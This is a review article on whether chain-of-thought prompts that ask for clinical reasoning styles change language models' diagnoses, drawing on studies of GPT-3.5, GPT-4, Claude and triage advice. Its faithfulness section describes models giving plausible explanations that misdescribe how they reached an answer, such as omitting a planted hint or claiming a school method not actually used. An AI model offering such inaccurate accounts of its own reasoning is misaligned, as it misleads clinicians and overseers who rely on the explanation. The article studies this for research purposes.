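# Chain-of-thought prompting for diagnosis by language models: does the reasoning style asked for change the answer?

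## Step-by-step prompts and diagnostic reasoning

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a large language model to write out reasoning steps before it answers. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2022 for problems such as school arithmetic. Medical researchers soon adopted it, usually for diagnosis, and some wrote prompts that name a style of clinical reasoning, such as differential diagnosis or Bayesian inference. Researchers disagree about whether such instructions change the diagnosis, and about whether the written reasoning shows how the model reached it.

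A vignette, or short written case, might describe a 55-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with a dry cough and severe chest pain that began that morning. He had a heart attack two months ago and received a stent. His temperature is 38.5 °C, and his heart makes a high-pitched scratching sound. His electrocardiogram (ECG) shows a change called ST elevation in most leads, but his level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is normal.

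A direct prompt asks only for the diagnosis, while a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt also asks for the reasoning that leads to it. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) uses a case of Dressler syndrome, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can follow a heart attack by some weeks. Its CoT prompt includes the instruction "Provide a step-by-step deduction that identifies the correct response" and an example answer for the model to imitate. The example runs roughly as follows: the patient has new chest pain soon after a heart attack, so the heart may be the source; the ECG shows widespread ST elevation and there is a scratching murmur; he likely has Dressler syndrome. A correct reply to a direct prompt would give the same diagnosis without the preceding steps.

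### How a chain could affect the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, write the probability of the k-th token as

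P(t_k | prompt, question, t_1, …, t_{k−1}).

The token depends on everything to the right of the bar. The words "Dressler syndrome" depend on the prompt and the case under a direct prompt, and also on the chain under a CoT prompt.

This could help in two ways. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a chain of a hundred tokens adds a hundred rounds of computation before the answer. The chain also records intermediate facts. Once the text contains the word "pericarditis", the model can use it when producing every later token, whereas under a direct prompt it has to get from a scratching sound to Dressler syndrome without writing anything down in between. But the formula allows the answer to depend on the chain without requiring it to. If the case alone gives "Dressler syndrome" a probability of 0.98, and that probability stays the same whatever the model writes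 in between, the chain has no effect on the answer.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities using grade-school word problems. In one variation, the models wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, which added tokens without content. In another, they wrote the reasoning after the answer, so that it could not influence the answer. Both variations scored about the same as a prompt with no reasoning. For those models and problems, then, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered.

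That is decent evidence about arithmetic, but it applies only loosely to diagnosis. In a word problem, each step usually produces a number used in the next. A vignette like the one above has several clues pointing to the same disease, so a model that has learned to associate them with that disease may be able to name it without writing the intermediate sentences.

### From worked examples to reasoning models

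In the "few-shot" method of Wei and colleagues, the prompt contains a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, and the model imitates the pattern on a new problem. Eight such examples more than doubled the score of the largest models on GSM8K, a standard set of math word problems. The gains were very small or negative on single-step problems. Models well below about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than without them.

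In a side experiment, Wei and colleagues had three people independently write chains of thought for the same exemplars, and one of them also wrote a deliberately terse version. Scores varied, but every set beat the standard prompt by a large margin, and Wei and colleagues concluded that success does not depend on a particular linguistic style. However, the chains differed in wording and used the same method, so the experiment did not vary the kind of reasoning, which is what the clinical prompts vary.

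Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the exemplars were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, then fed the question and that reasoning back in with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Commonsense questions did not benefit, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. It is not obvious whether diagnosis is more like the arithmetic problems or the commonsense questions, because some vignettes call for several linked inferences and others mostly call for knowing the disease.

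Wang and colleagues then exploited the fact that a model can draw its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so that the same prompt yields different chains on different runs. Their method, self-consistency, samples many chains (40 in the main experiments) and takes the most common final answer. In effect it estimates

P(answer | case) = Σ P(chain | case) × P(answer | case, chain),

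with the sum running over all the chains the model might write. With Google's PaLM model this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, though on CommonsenseQA only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

The same randomness makes it harder to compare prompts. If a model gives one diagnosis under a direct prompt and another under a CoT prompt, the change, or flip, may come from the prompt or from the randomness. To tell which, a study has to run each prompt more than once or switch the randomness off. Voting is also harder with free-text answers. Wang and colleagues note that it needs either a fixed set of answers or some measure of whether two answers agree. For example, counting "Dressler syndrome" and "post-myocardial infarction syndrome" as the same vote requires knowing that they are the same disease.

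In all this work, the model writes out a chain of thought because the prompt asks for one, but more recent models do so without being asked. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, describes large reasoning models as models that developers train to reason at length before they answer, and gives OpenAI's o1 series as the example. Training often begins with worked examples of reasoning and continues with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those that score well. With such a model, a direct prompt no longer guarantees a direct answer, because the model may write several pages of reasoning before it gives a two-word reply. Users often cannot read that reasoning. OpenAI showed users of o1 a summary instead, which can leave out parts of the chain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Savage and colleagues tested, are not reasoning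 models in this sense, so the contrast between the two kinds of prompt is cleaner for them.

### The four clinical styles

Besides the ordinary CoT prompt, Savage and colleagues wrote four prompts that each ask for a kind of reasoning familiar from medical training. Each includes the same two example cases, solved with that kind of reasoning. The table shows how the four differ on the chest-pain case.

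| Style | What the prompt asks for | How the exemplar reaches Dressler syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | Associations between a disease and its symptoms, signs and laboratory results | Matches the recent heart attack, chest pain, ST elevation and scratching sound to the disease in one sentence |
| Differential diagnosis | A list of candidate diseases, then deduction to one of them | Lists six candidates, among them pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection, then cites the sound and the ECG |
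| Analytic | The physiology or biochemistry behind the illness | Heart attack inflames the heart muscle; the inflamed sac around it rubs, which explains the sound and the ECG |
| Bayesian | A starting probability, revised with each finding | Starts at 0.01%, then rises to 5%, 10% and 55% |

The intuitive style corresponds to what doctors call pattern recognition. Corazza, Lenti and Howdle (2020), in *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine*, describe it as fast, largely unconscious and typical of experienced physicians, who store diseases as "illness scripts", short narratives of who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how it shows. Their example is a young woman with chronic diarrhoea, iron-deficiency anaemia, a late first period and no abdominal pain. A doctor who has met similar patients thinks of coeliac disease almost at once, while a doctor without that script may need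 a costly series of tests. Pattern recognition suits typical presentations but goes wrong when a patient who looks typical of one disease has another.

Differential diagnosis is meant for patients whose findings fit several diseases. *Teaching heuristics and mnemonics to improve generation of differential diagnoses* defines it as producing and prioritising a list of possible diagnoses for a given presentation. The doctor then asks what each disease on the list would predict and looks for findings that separate them. The list is meant to keep alternatives in view, since doctors tend to settle on a diagnosis too early. By that standard, the exemplar is rather weak. It names a new heart attack among the candidates but, like all five chains for this case, never mentions the normal troponin, which is the best evidence against one.

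Corazza and colleagues use "analytical" for any slow, deliberate testing of hypotheses, which would include working through a differential. The analytic prompt asks more narrowly for an explanation from pathophysiology, the mechanism by which a disease produces its signs. In practice, doctors use this kind of reasoning mainly to check an idea they already have. For example, *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* points out that if breathlessness comes from heart failure, the hormone BNP should be raised and the vena cava, the large vein leading to the heart, should be dilated. *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records* even calls causal reasoning "not useful for forming hypotheses".

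Knowing the causal mechanisms of diseases also helps people learn to recognise them. In *Exploring cognitive integration of basic science and its effect on diagnostic reasoning*, Lisk, Agur and Woods (2016) taught massage-therapy students four easily confused conditions of the hand and arm, and taught half the students the causal mechanisms as well. A week later, those students diagnosed 65% of test cases correctly, against 46% for the others. Lisk and colleagues add that people who use such knowledge may not voice it. A doctor's spoken reasoning, too, can leave out part of what produced the diagnosis.

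Bayesian reasoning starts with how common a disease is among similar patients and uses Bayes' theorem to revise that probability as findings come in. It is mainly used to keep doctors from diagnosing a rare disease just because the symptoms look typical of it. Corazza and colleagues call clinicians "natural Bayesians" but grant that very few of them do the calculation. *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods* cites studies in which physicians' probability estimates were highly inaccurate, usually because the physicians adjusted them too little in response to new evidence. The Bayesian exemplar also contains no calculation and gives no source for its numbers. Its last step attaches the 55% to a heart attack, then concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome.

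Research on doctors gives some reason to doubt that the choice of style should matter, although Savage and colleagues expected the clinical prompts to beat the ordinary one. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, review four decades of studies and find that students form early hypotheses and test them just as experienced doctors do. The experts' hypotheses are better because they know more about diseases. Courses that teach reasoning as a general skill have had little or no effect on diagnostic performance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, likewise finds no support for the common belief that slower deliberation would prevent most errors.

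If language models are like doctors in this respect, asking for a particular reasoning style should help little, whether or not the model has learned about the disease. The comparison is quite uncertain, because a doctor can think without speaking, whereas a model gets extra computation from writing out its reasoning.

### Test cases and scoring

Most experiments draw their vignettes from MedQA, a collection of medical examination questions introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). The English part has 12,723 questions in the format of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each with four options, one of them correct; *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) lists a test set of 1,273. Some questions ask for a single fact. Others describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test,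 so an overall MedQA score does not measure diagnosis alone. Jin and colleagues took all the questions from freely accessible websites, so a model's training text may include them and their answers. The model could then answer a question correctly from memory under any prompt.

A program scores a multiple-choice answer by finding the letter the model chose and comparing it with the key. Even this simple procedure can distort a comparison of prompts. When Kojima and colleagues used one closing phrase to draw out answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. With another phrase, it lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 52.3%. A score of 12.7% is far below what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions, so the model was presumably failing to give its answer in a form the program could read.

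Multiple-choice options complicate research on reasoning style because the four options already form a differential diagnosis, so a prompt that asks the model to list one adds less. Savage and colleagues removed the options. They kept only questions that ask for a diagnosis, excluded the first stage of the examination because it mostly tests memorised facts, and ended up with 518 free-text test questions. Two blinded physicians graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. An answer counted as correct if it was as correct and as specific as the official one. The graders agreed on at least 97% of answers. This method is slow and expensive, but it removes the 25% that a model could score by guessing.

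For harder cases, the same researchers used the Case Records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes for teaching. Each record contains a long account of a real patient, an expert's discussion and a final diagnosis. The researchers took the 310 most recent records and excluded ten that had no definitive diagnosis or were too long for the model.

Patient records are another source of cases, and the closest to practice. The writer of an examination question or published case already knew the answer and chose which findings to report. Such vignettes also skip the patient interview, where a doctor decides what to ask and what to set aside. Corazza and colleagues call this interview the most important phase of diagnosis in internal medicine. Records retain more irrelevant detail, but the recorded diagnosis may be wrong, which makes scoring less certain.

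### Changed, used or faithful

Claims about CoT in medicine often conflate three questions: whether the prompt changes the answer, whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and whether that reasoning accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

Researchers can test whether the prompt changes the answer by giving a model the same cases with different prompts and counting how many diagnoses change. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this. If a new prompt corrects ten answers out of a hundred and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though twenty patients have a different diagnosis.

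A model's chain of thought is causally used if altering it can alter the answer. A change in the answer when the prompt changes does not establish this, because the instruction might affect the answer directly. The words "differential diagnosis", for instance, could make the model more likely to name rare diseases even if it wrote no list. The chain might also be used when the answer stays the same under both prompts. A model might answer "Dressler syndrome" each time, yet switch to aortic dissection under the chain-of-thought prompt if someone rewrote its chain to support that diagnosis.

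Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and as plausible to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when it causally affects the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, imagine a model calculating the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm when the prompt contains a false hint that the sum is 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32, so the answer follows from the written step, but the chain never mentions that the number came from the hint.

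A model's explanation can be convincing and contain no visible errors, yet misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Such an explanation is harder to suspect than a chain that ends in a wrong answer. Barez and colleagues cite an example from Lindsey and colleagues, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and correctly got 95. When asked how, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. But Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's internal activity and found that it had combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, a stored response for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The explanation left out the table. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the example does not show that chains written before an answer fail in the same way.

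A medical example would be a model that saw the chest-pain question in its training text and remembers the answer. Its chain of thought might cite the scratching sound and the ECG, and a cardiologist would agree with every step, but the model would have recalled the answer without using that reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they could only judge whether it is faithful if they already knew how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. Barez and colleagues are stricter in requiring a faithful chain to be sound, meaning that it follows correct standards of reasoning, although they concede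 that a model may itself reason badly. The concession seems right, and it counts against the requirement, because an accurate record of a bad inference is still faithful and is the most useful kind for anyone investigating a misdiagnosis.

How much faithfulness matters depends on the use. Savage and colleagues want a physician to read the chain and judge whether the diagnosis is sound. That use can tolerate some unfaithfulness, because an argument can be good even if it isn't how the model reached its answer. A hospital that reads chains to find out whether a model is swayed by a patient's race or a referring doctor's guess needs them to be faithful, because an unfaithful chain would omit that influence. Medical papers often treat the chain as an account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on CoT, and it found that central claims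 depended on this assumption in 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

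## Experiments comparing one reasoning style with another

Several later studies build on the experiment by Savage and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same free-text questions with an ordinary CoT prompt and with a separate prompt for each of the four clinical styles. The instructions differ by only a few words. For example, the intuitive prompt includes "symptom, signs, and laboratory disease associations", the analytic prompt includes "analytic reasoning to deduce the physiologic or biochemical pathophysiology of the patient", and the Bayesian prompt includes "a prior probability that is updated with new information in the history".

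The two exemplars in each prompt probably show the model more about the style than the instruction does. Besides the chest-pain case, Savage and colleagues used the case of an 80-year-old woman who becomes breathless and drowsy soon after hip surgery and has small red spots (petechiae) on her chest. She has a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow enters the blood and blocks small vessels. The ordinary chain mentions the surgery, the petechiae and her need for oxygen. The intuitive chain adds her mental state and fits all the findings into one sentence. The differential chain lists six conditions and ends with fat embolism because of the petechiae. The analytic chain explains how fat globules produce each sign, and the Bayesian chain raises the probability of fat embolism from 0.05% to 60% in three steps.

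### Results on examination questions and published cases

GPT-3.5 answered all 518 test questions. GPT-4 answered 498, because OpenAI's interface returned errors for the other 20. The table gives each prompt's accuracy and its difference, in percentage points, from the accuracy of the ordinary CoT prompt. The brackets hold confidence intervals, the ranges of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

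| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Difference | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoT | 46% | – | 76% | – |
| Intuitive | 48% | +1.7 (−2.5 to +5.9) | 77% | +0.8 (−3.6 to +5.2) |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | −8.9 (−14 to −3.4) | 78% | +2.2 (−2.3 to +6.7) |
| Analytic | 40% | −6.0 (−11 to −1.5) | 78% | +1.6 (−2.4 to +5.6) |
| Bayesian | 42% | −4.4 (−9.1 to +0.2) | 72% | −3.4 (−9.1 to +1.2) |

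Savage and colleagues made four comparisons per model. Because each extra comparison raises the odds of a chance finding, they applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by four to get 0.0125. On GPT-3.5, the differential diagnosis and analytic prompts were significantly worse than the ordinary one (p < 0.001 and p = 0.001), while the Bayesian prompt just missed the threshold (p = 0.02). All three still beat the 31% that GPT-3.5 scored without any reasoning. On GPT-4, no style differed significantly from the ordinary prompt, and the Bayesian prompt came closest (p = 0.07).

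These GPT-4 results rule out a large benefit for these questions and prompts, but they do not show that the styles are equally good. The interval for differential diagnosis runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 6.7, and a gain of 6.7 points would matter to a hospital.

Savage and colleagues then tested differential diagnosis, the style with the highest GPT-4 score, on the 300 NEJM cases. It scored 34%, against 38% for the ordinary prompt (a difference of −4.2 points, interval −11.4 to +2.1, p = 0.09). Some decline on new cases was likely, because the highest of several similar scores is usually partly due to luck. The result is still a little surprising, since a broad list of candidates should help most with obscure diseases. The styles also ranked differently on GPT-3.5, where differential diagnosis scored lowest.

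A case in the 2023 preprint by Savage and colleagues suggests how asking for a differential diagnosis can hurt a weaker model. A woman develops a cough and fever after hiking in Mississippi and has a fungus in her lung fluid. The correct answer is histoplasmosis, an infection common in that region. Under the differential diagnosis prompt, GPT-3.5 listed five conditions, left out histoplasmosis, and chose coccidioidomycosis, another fungal disease. The model tends to pick from the list it has written, so a list without the right disease can be worse than no list. But one case can't establish that incomplete lists explain the 8.9-point loss, and GPT-3.5 also got this question wrong under the other four prompts.

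### Other differences between the five prompts

The prompts differ in more than style. In the fat embolism exemplar, the intuitive chain has about 30 words, the ordinary one 40, the differential 50, the Bayesian 60 and the analytic 70. GPT-3.5 scored highest with the two prompts that had the shortest chains. Longer exemplars may have led the model to write longer chains and make more mistakes, in which case length would explain part of the apparent effect of style. The chains also cite different findings, so they teach the model to use different findings.

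The experiment tested each of the five styles with only one instruction and one pair of exemplars, so a difference in scores could come from the style or from the wording of the prompt. Wei and colleagues had several people write exemplars for arithmetic and found that scores varied from writer to writer. A good test of clinical styles would have several physicians each write exemplars in every style, then check whether scores differ more between styles than between writers.

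Savage and colleagues developed the clinical prompts by repeatedly measuring GPT-3.5's accuracy on a separate set of 95 questions. They found that prompts worked better when they encouraged step-by-step reasoning without specifying the steps and stuck to one clinical strategy. This tuning should have favoured the clinical prompts on GPT-3.5, which makes their poor results on that model more convincing. The researchers used the same prompts on GPT-4 without tuning them for it, so better ones may exist for that model.

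Savage and colleagues also used self-consistency with GPT-3.5 but not with GPT-4, for which it was not available to them. In the preprint, they attribute the difference between the models' results to progress in reasoning ability. That is probably the main reason, but the experiment wasn't designed to compare models.

### Three explanations for the GPT-4 result

Savage and colleagues offer three explanations for why GPT-4 did not benefit from the clinical reasoning styles. GPT-4 may reason so differently from doctors that strategies designed for them do not help it. It may reach the diagnosis in its own way and then write an explanation in the requested format. Or it may already extract all the information in the vignettes, so a better strategy could not improve its answers.

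The last explanation fits the examination questions better than the NEJM cases. GPT-4 missed 62% of the NEJM cases under the ordinary prompt. Some of those records may lack the information anyone would need to name the disease, but it is hard to believe that all of them do. The first explanation assumes that these strategies improve doctors' accuracy. Schmidt and Mamede found that courses teaching reasoning as a general skill have done little for diagnostic performance, so GPT-4 may be more like a doctor in this respect than Savage and colleagues suppose.

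For anyone who wants to learn from the chain, the most important possibility is that it explains an answer the model already had. GPT-4's answers to the Mississippi question are compatible with this. All five chains follow their assigned formats and end in histoplasmosis. The Bayesian chain raises the probability partly because the patient "has not improved with the use of an albuterol inhaler". In the vignette, she uses the inhaler for asthma, but there is no mention of whether her present symptoms responded to it. A model that already had its answer might well invent evidence to fill out the format, but a model that was reasoning its way to the answer could make the same mistake.

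If GPT-4 always chose a diagnosis first and then produced reasoning to fit it, asking for a different reasoning style would not change the diagnosis. The accuracy figures don't give the number of changed diagnoses, which is needed to test this.

### How many diagnoses changed

If one prompt gets 76% of questions right and another gets 78%, the two could differ in correctness on anywhere from 2% to 46% of questions. The difference is 2% if the second prompt is right wherever the first is. It is 46% if they never fail on the same question, because the first then fails on 24% and the second on a different 22%.

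Savage and colleagues don't give the number for GPT-4, but it is possible to estimate it from their statistics. They used McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that both prompts got right or both got wrong. If b questions go from wrong to right under the new prompt and c go from right to wrong, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

The differential diagnosis prompt's net gain of 2.2 points means that it corrected 11 more answers than it spoiled. The p-value of 0.24 corresponds to a test statistic of about 1.38, which implies that about 88 answers changed between right and wrong. The total is about 72 if the calculation included the usual correction for small samples, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. So the prompt probably corrected between 40 and 50 answers and spoiled between 30 and 40. The confidence intervals in the preprint give similar totals for all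 four styles, roughly 55 to 85 changes each, or 11% to 17% of the questions.

These estimates still miss changes from one wrong diagnosis to another. On the Mississippi question, GPT-3.5 scored zero under all five prompts, but it diagnosed coccidioidomycosis under two, an unspecified fungal pneumonia under two others and blastomycosis under the Bayesian one. Savage and colleagues published all the responses and the graders' marks, so someone could count every changed diagnosis directly.

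In *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. In one condition the model read the original case, and in another it read only a summary it had written earlier. It diagnosed 182 cases correctly (56.5%) from the original text and 181 (56.2%) from the summary. But 25 cases were correct only with the original text and 24 only with the summary, so changing the input changed whether the diagnosis was correct in 49 cases (15%).

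The choice of prompt can also affect some groups of patients more than others, which overall accuracy does not show. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* counts statistically significant differences in accuracy between patients of different race or sex, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found ten with a basic prompt, four with self-consistency and none with a chain-of-thought prompt. This count is a crude measure, because a gap that shrinks only slightly can fall below the significance threshold and no longer be counted.

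### Separating the prompt from chance

Some of these flips would also occur between two runs of the same prompt. Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly with probability p under one prompt and q under another. A single run of each prompt will then differ in correctness with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs of the first prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two from the probability of a difference between prompts leaves

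(p − q)².

The part of the flip rate that comes from the prompt is the rate at which runs under two different prompts disagree, minus the average rate at which repeated runs of the same prompt disagree. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time under both prompts, single runs will disagree 42% of the time, with one right and the other wrong, even though the prompt has no effect. If it gets the question right 90% of the time under one prompt and 50% under the other, they will disagree 50% of the time. Repeated runs of the same prompt would disagree 34% of the time on average, so only 16 percentage points come from the prompt.

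For GPT-4, Savage and colleagues graded only one answer per question and prompt, so their results can't show how much of the estimated 11% to 17% is due to chance. If two runs of the ordinary prompt also differed on 15% of the questions, the reasoning styles might have had almost no effect. Sonoda and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. They note that this doesn't make the output perfectly repeatable, but most of their 49 changes presumably came from the new input.

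A prompt can change a model's answers for reasons other than the reasoning style it asks for. Sonoda and colleagues cite work by Fukushima and colleagues, who raised accuracy by telling a model that its cases came from a journal quiz and lowered it by telling the model, falsely, that they came from primary care. Neither instruction mentions how to reason. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) compares English and French prompts. On 14 head-and-neck cases, GPT-4-Turbo's median score was 17.5 in English and 14.5 in French, and the share of answers with full marks was 50% in English and 7% in French. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had a median of 18 in both languages. Fourteen cases are very few, but the example suggests that an experiment on style should also reword each prompt without changing the style, and check that changing the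 style makes a bigger difference.

### Prompts that changed the advice

The best evidence that a reasoning style can change what a model recommends comes from *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026), a study of advice on whether and where to seek care. It used 45 real questions from a website where people describe their symptoms to doctors. One person had noticed a dent in the lower leg after sitting with crossed legs. Two physicians agreed that 2 of the cases called for emergency care, 30 for a non-emergency visit to a doctor and 13 for self-care. Ten OpenAI models answered every question ten times under each of three prompts, giving 13,500 answers.

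The default prompt asked only for the category. The other two asked for written reasoning first, and their instructions came from research on how people make decisions in uncertain, real situations. The recognition-primed prompt, which resembles the intuitive style, asked "Does this situation match any typical cases you know?" It then told the model to imagine following the usual advice and to revise it if it wouldn't work. The data-frame prompt, which is closer to differential diagnosis, told the model to settle on an interpretation of the case (a "frame"), look for details that didn't fit, and compare it with other interpretations.

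Overall accuracy was 63.3% with the default prompt, 67.6% with the recognition-primed prompt and 66.7% with the data-frame prompt. Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001), and almost all of the improvement came from the self-care cases.

| Correct advice | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (2 cases) | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Non-emergency (30 cases) | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
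| Self-care (13 cases) | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |

With ten runs per case, these gains are very unlikely to come from random sampling, but the number of cases is small. The self-care result depends on 13 questions, and another 13 might have given a larger gain or none. The statistical analysis allows some cases to be harder than others but assumes that a prompt has the same effect in every case, on the statistical model's scale. Yet the recognition-primed prompt raised accuracy in 18 cases and lowered it in 13, with a median rise of 18 points and a median fall of 5. The reported significance therefore probably overstates how confident we can be that the gains would extend to new cases.

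A more serious problem is that the study had no ordinary CoT prompt. The new prompts add both a style and written reasoning, so the study can't show which of these helped. Kopka and Feufel reply that the reasoning models improved too, although those models reason before answering under any prompt. That is a fair point, but their figures weaken it. The recognition-primed prompt raised accuracy by an average of 6 points in the five models that don't reason first and by less than 3 points in the five that do. One would expect this difference if much of the gain came from writing out any reasoning at all. However, Kopka and Feufel also report a larger improvement for the reasoning models in terms of odds, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

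### Better reasoning or less caution

The new prompts might have helped the models tell minor problems from serious ones. Alternatively, they might have only lowered the models' threshold for recommending self-care, without improving their reasoning about the cases.

Any shift towards less urgent advice would have raised the scores in this study, because 88% of all errors were recommendations for more urgent care than the patient needed. Such a shift alone is consistent with the steady accuracy on non-emergency cases. A less cautious model should wrongly tell some of those patients to stay at home, but it would also send fewer of them to the emergency room, and the two changes could cancel out.

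The prompts seem to have changed how cautious individual models' advice was. With the default prompt, GPT-4.1 never recommended self-care in 130 answers to the self-care cases. With the recognition-primed prompt it did so 57 times, but its correct answers on non-emergency cases dropped from 270 to 250 out of 300. The smaller o4 mini gained 22 correct answers on self-care cases and lost 16 on non-emergency ones. GPT-4.1 mini had the largest gain of any model, 13 points with the data-frame prompt, but got no self-care cases right. Its improvement came from the non-emergency cases, where its accuracy rose from 68% to 87%, presumably because it recommended emergency care less often.

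The prompts may still have improved GPT-4.1's reasoning. It gained many more correct answers than it lost, so it could evidently tell the two kinds of case apart to some extent. But it might have had that ability all along, and the default prompt may have hidden it by leading the model to always recommend a doctor. Kopka and Feufel suggest that the prompts help models reconsider overly cautious advice, which is close to the threshold explanation. A simple test would be to add a sentence to the default prompt saying that self-care is often appropriate. If that produced the same gain, the reasoning style would be unnecessary. The study would also need more emergencies, because two are too few to measure how often a less cautious model would miss them.

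GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, didn't benefit from the new prompts. The version that doesn't reason before answering scored 57.8% with the default prompt, and 56.4% and 55.3% with the new ones. The reasoning version scored between 51.8% and 53.1%. Both versions almost never recommended self-care with any of the prompts. Kopka and Feufel think OpenAI may have made GPT-5.2 more likely to recommend professional care.

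However, the version without prior reasoning changed some of its answers. Kopka and Feufel measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The recognition-primed prompt lowered kappa from 0.926 to 0.742. The share of cases that the model got right at least once in ten runs rose from 60% to 73%. Average accuracy hardly changed, because the model now occasionally gave correct advice on some cases it had always got wrong, but new errors on other cases offset those gains.

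### Organising the findings first

Besides the summary-only condition, Sonoda and colleagues tested a two-step prompt based on a common habit of doctors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first sorted the case into categories such as history, symptoms, laboratory results and imaging. It then made a diagnosis with access to both the original text and its own summary. This raised accuracy from 56.5% with an ordinary CoT prompt to 60.6% (p = 0.042). The two-step prompt corrected 27 diagnoses and made 14 correct ones wrong.

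In one of the corrected cases, a patient with neurological symptoms had a history of rashes that doctors had diagnosed as acute neutrophilic dermatosis. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered neuro-Behçet's disease. With the two-step prompt, it connected the skin diagnosis to Sweet's syndrome and correctly answered neuro-Sweet disease, adding that the patient lacked the ulcers typical of Behçet's. When given only the summary, it again answered neuro-Behçet's disease. Sonoda and colleagues suggest that the summary loses some information or that the model benefits from seeing the case in two forms.

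The evidence for the gain is only moderate. Sonoda and colleagues compared three conditions on two measures, making six tests, without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and the p-value for the gain was 0.042. The correct disease was also among the model's top three diagnoses more often, at 70.5% against 66.5%, and that result would pass the corrected threshold (p = 0.005). The prompts also assign different roles, which could matter because these are radiology cases. The first step describes the model as "an experienced Diagnostic Radiologist", while the ordinary prompt describes it as a hypothetical physician. A fair comparison would use the same role for both and give the ordinary prompt an equally long first step, perhaps a plain paraphrase of the case.

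### Checking a differential against typical symptoms

*Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dual-Inf, a system that reasons from symptoms to diseases and from diseases back to symptoms. One call to the model proposes diagnoses and gives reasons for each. A second lists the symptoms that those diseases usually cause. A third compares the lists with the patient's notes, removes faulty reasons and adds missing ones. If a diagnosis has fewer than three supporting reasons, the system sends it back to the first step, for up to five rounds.

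Three physicians prepared the test, which used 560 short clinical notes averaging between four and five acceptable diagnoses each. The score was the proportion of diagnoses the system got right. With GPT-4, Dual-Inf scored 0.533 and self-consistency with five chains scored 0.472. The reported differences imply scores of about 0.453 for a diagnostic prompt taken from Savage and colleagues and 0.440 for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

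The clinical prompt beat the ordinary one by about 0.013, while sampling five ordinary chains and combining them gained 0.032. In this test, more computation helped more than a change of style. The same could be true of Dual-Inf, which calls the model several times per round and may run for five rounds. Zhou and colleagues report that removing any component lowers performance, but that doesn't separate the effect of checking backwards from that of the extra attempts. Doing so would require comparing Dual-Inf with self-consistency using the same number of model calls.

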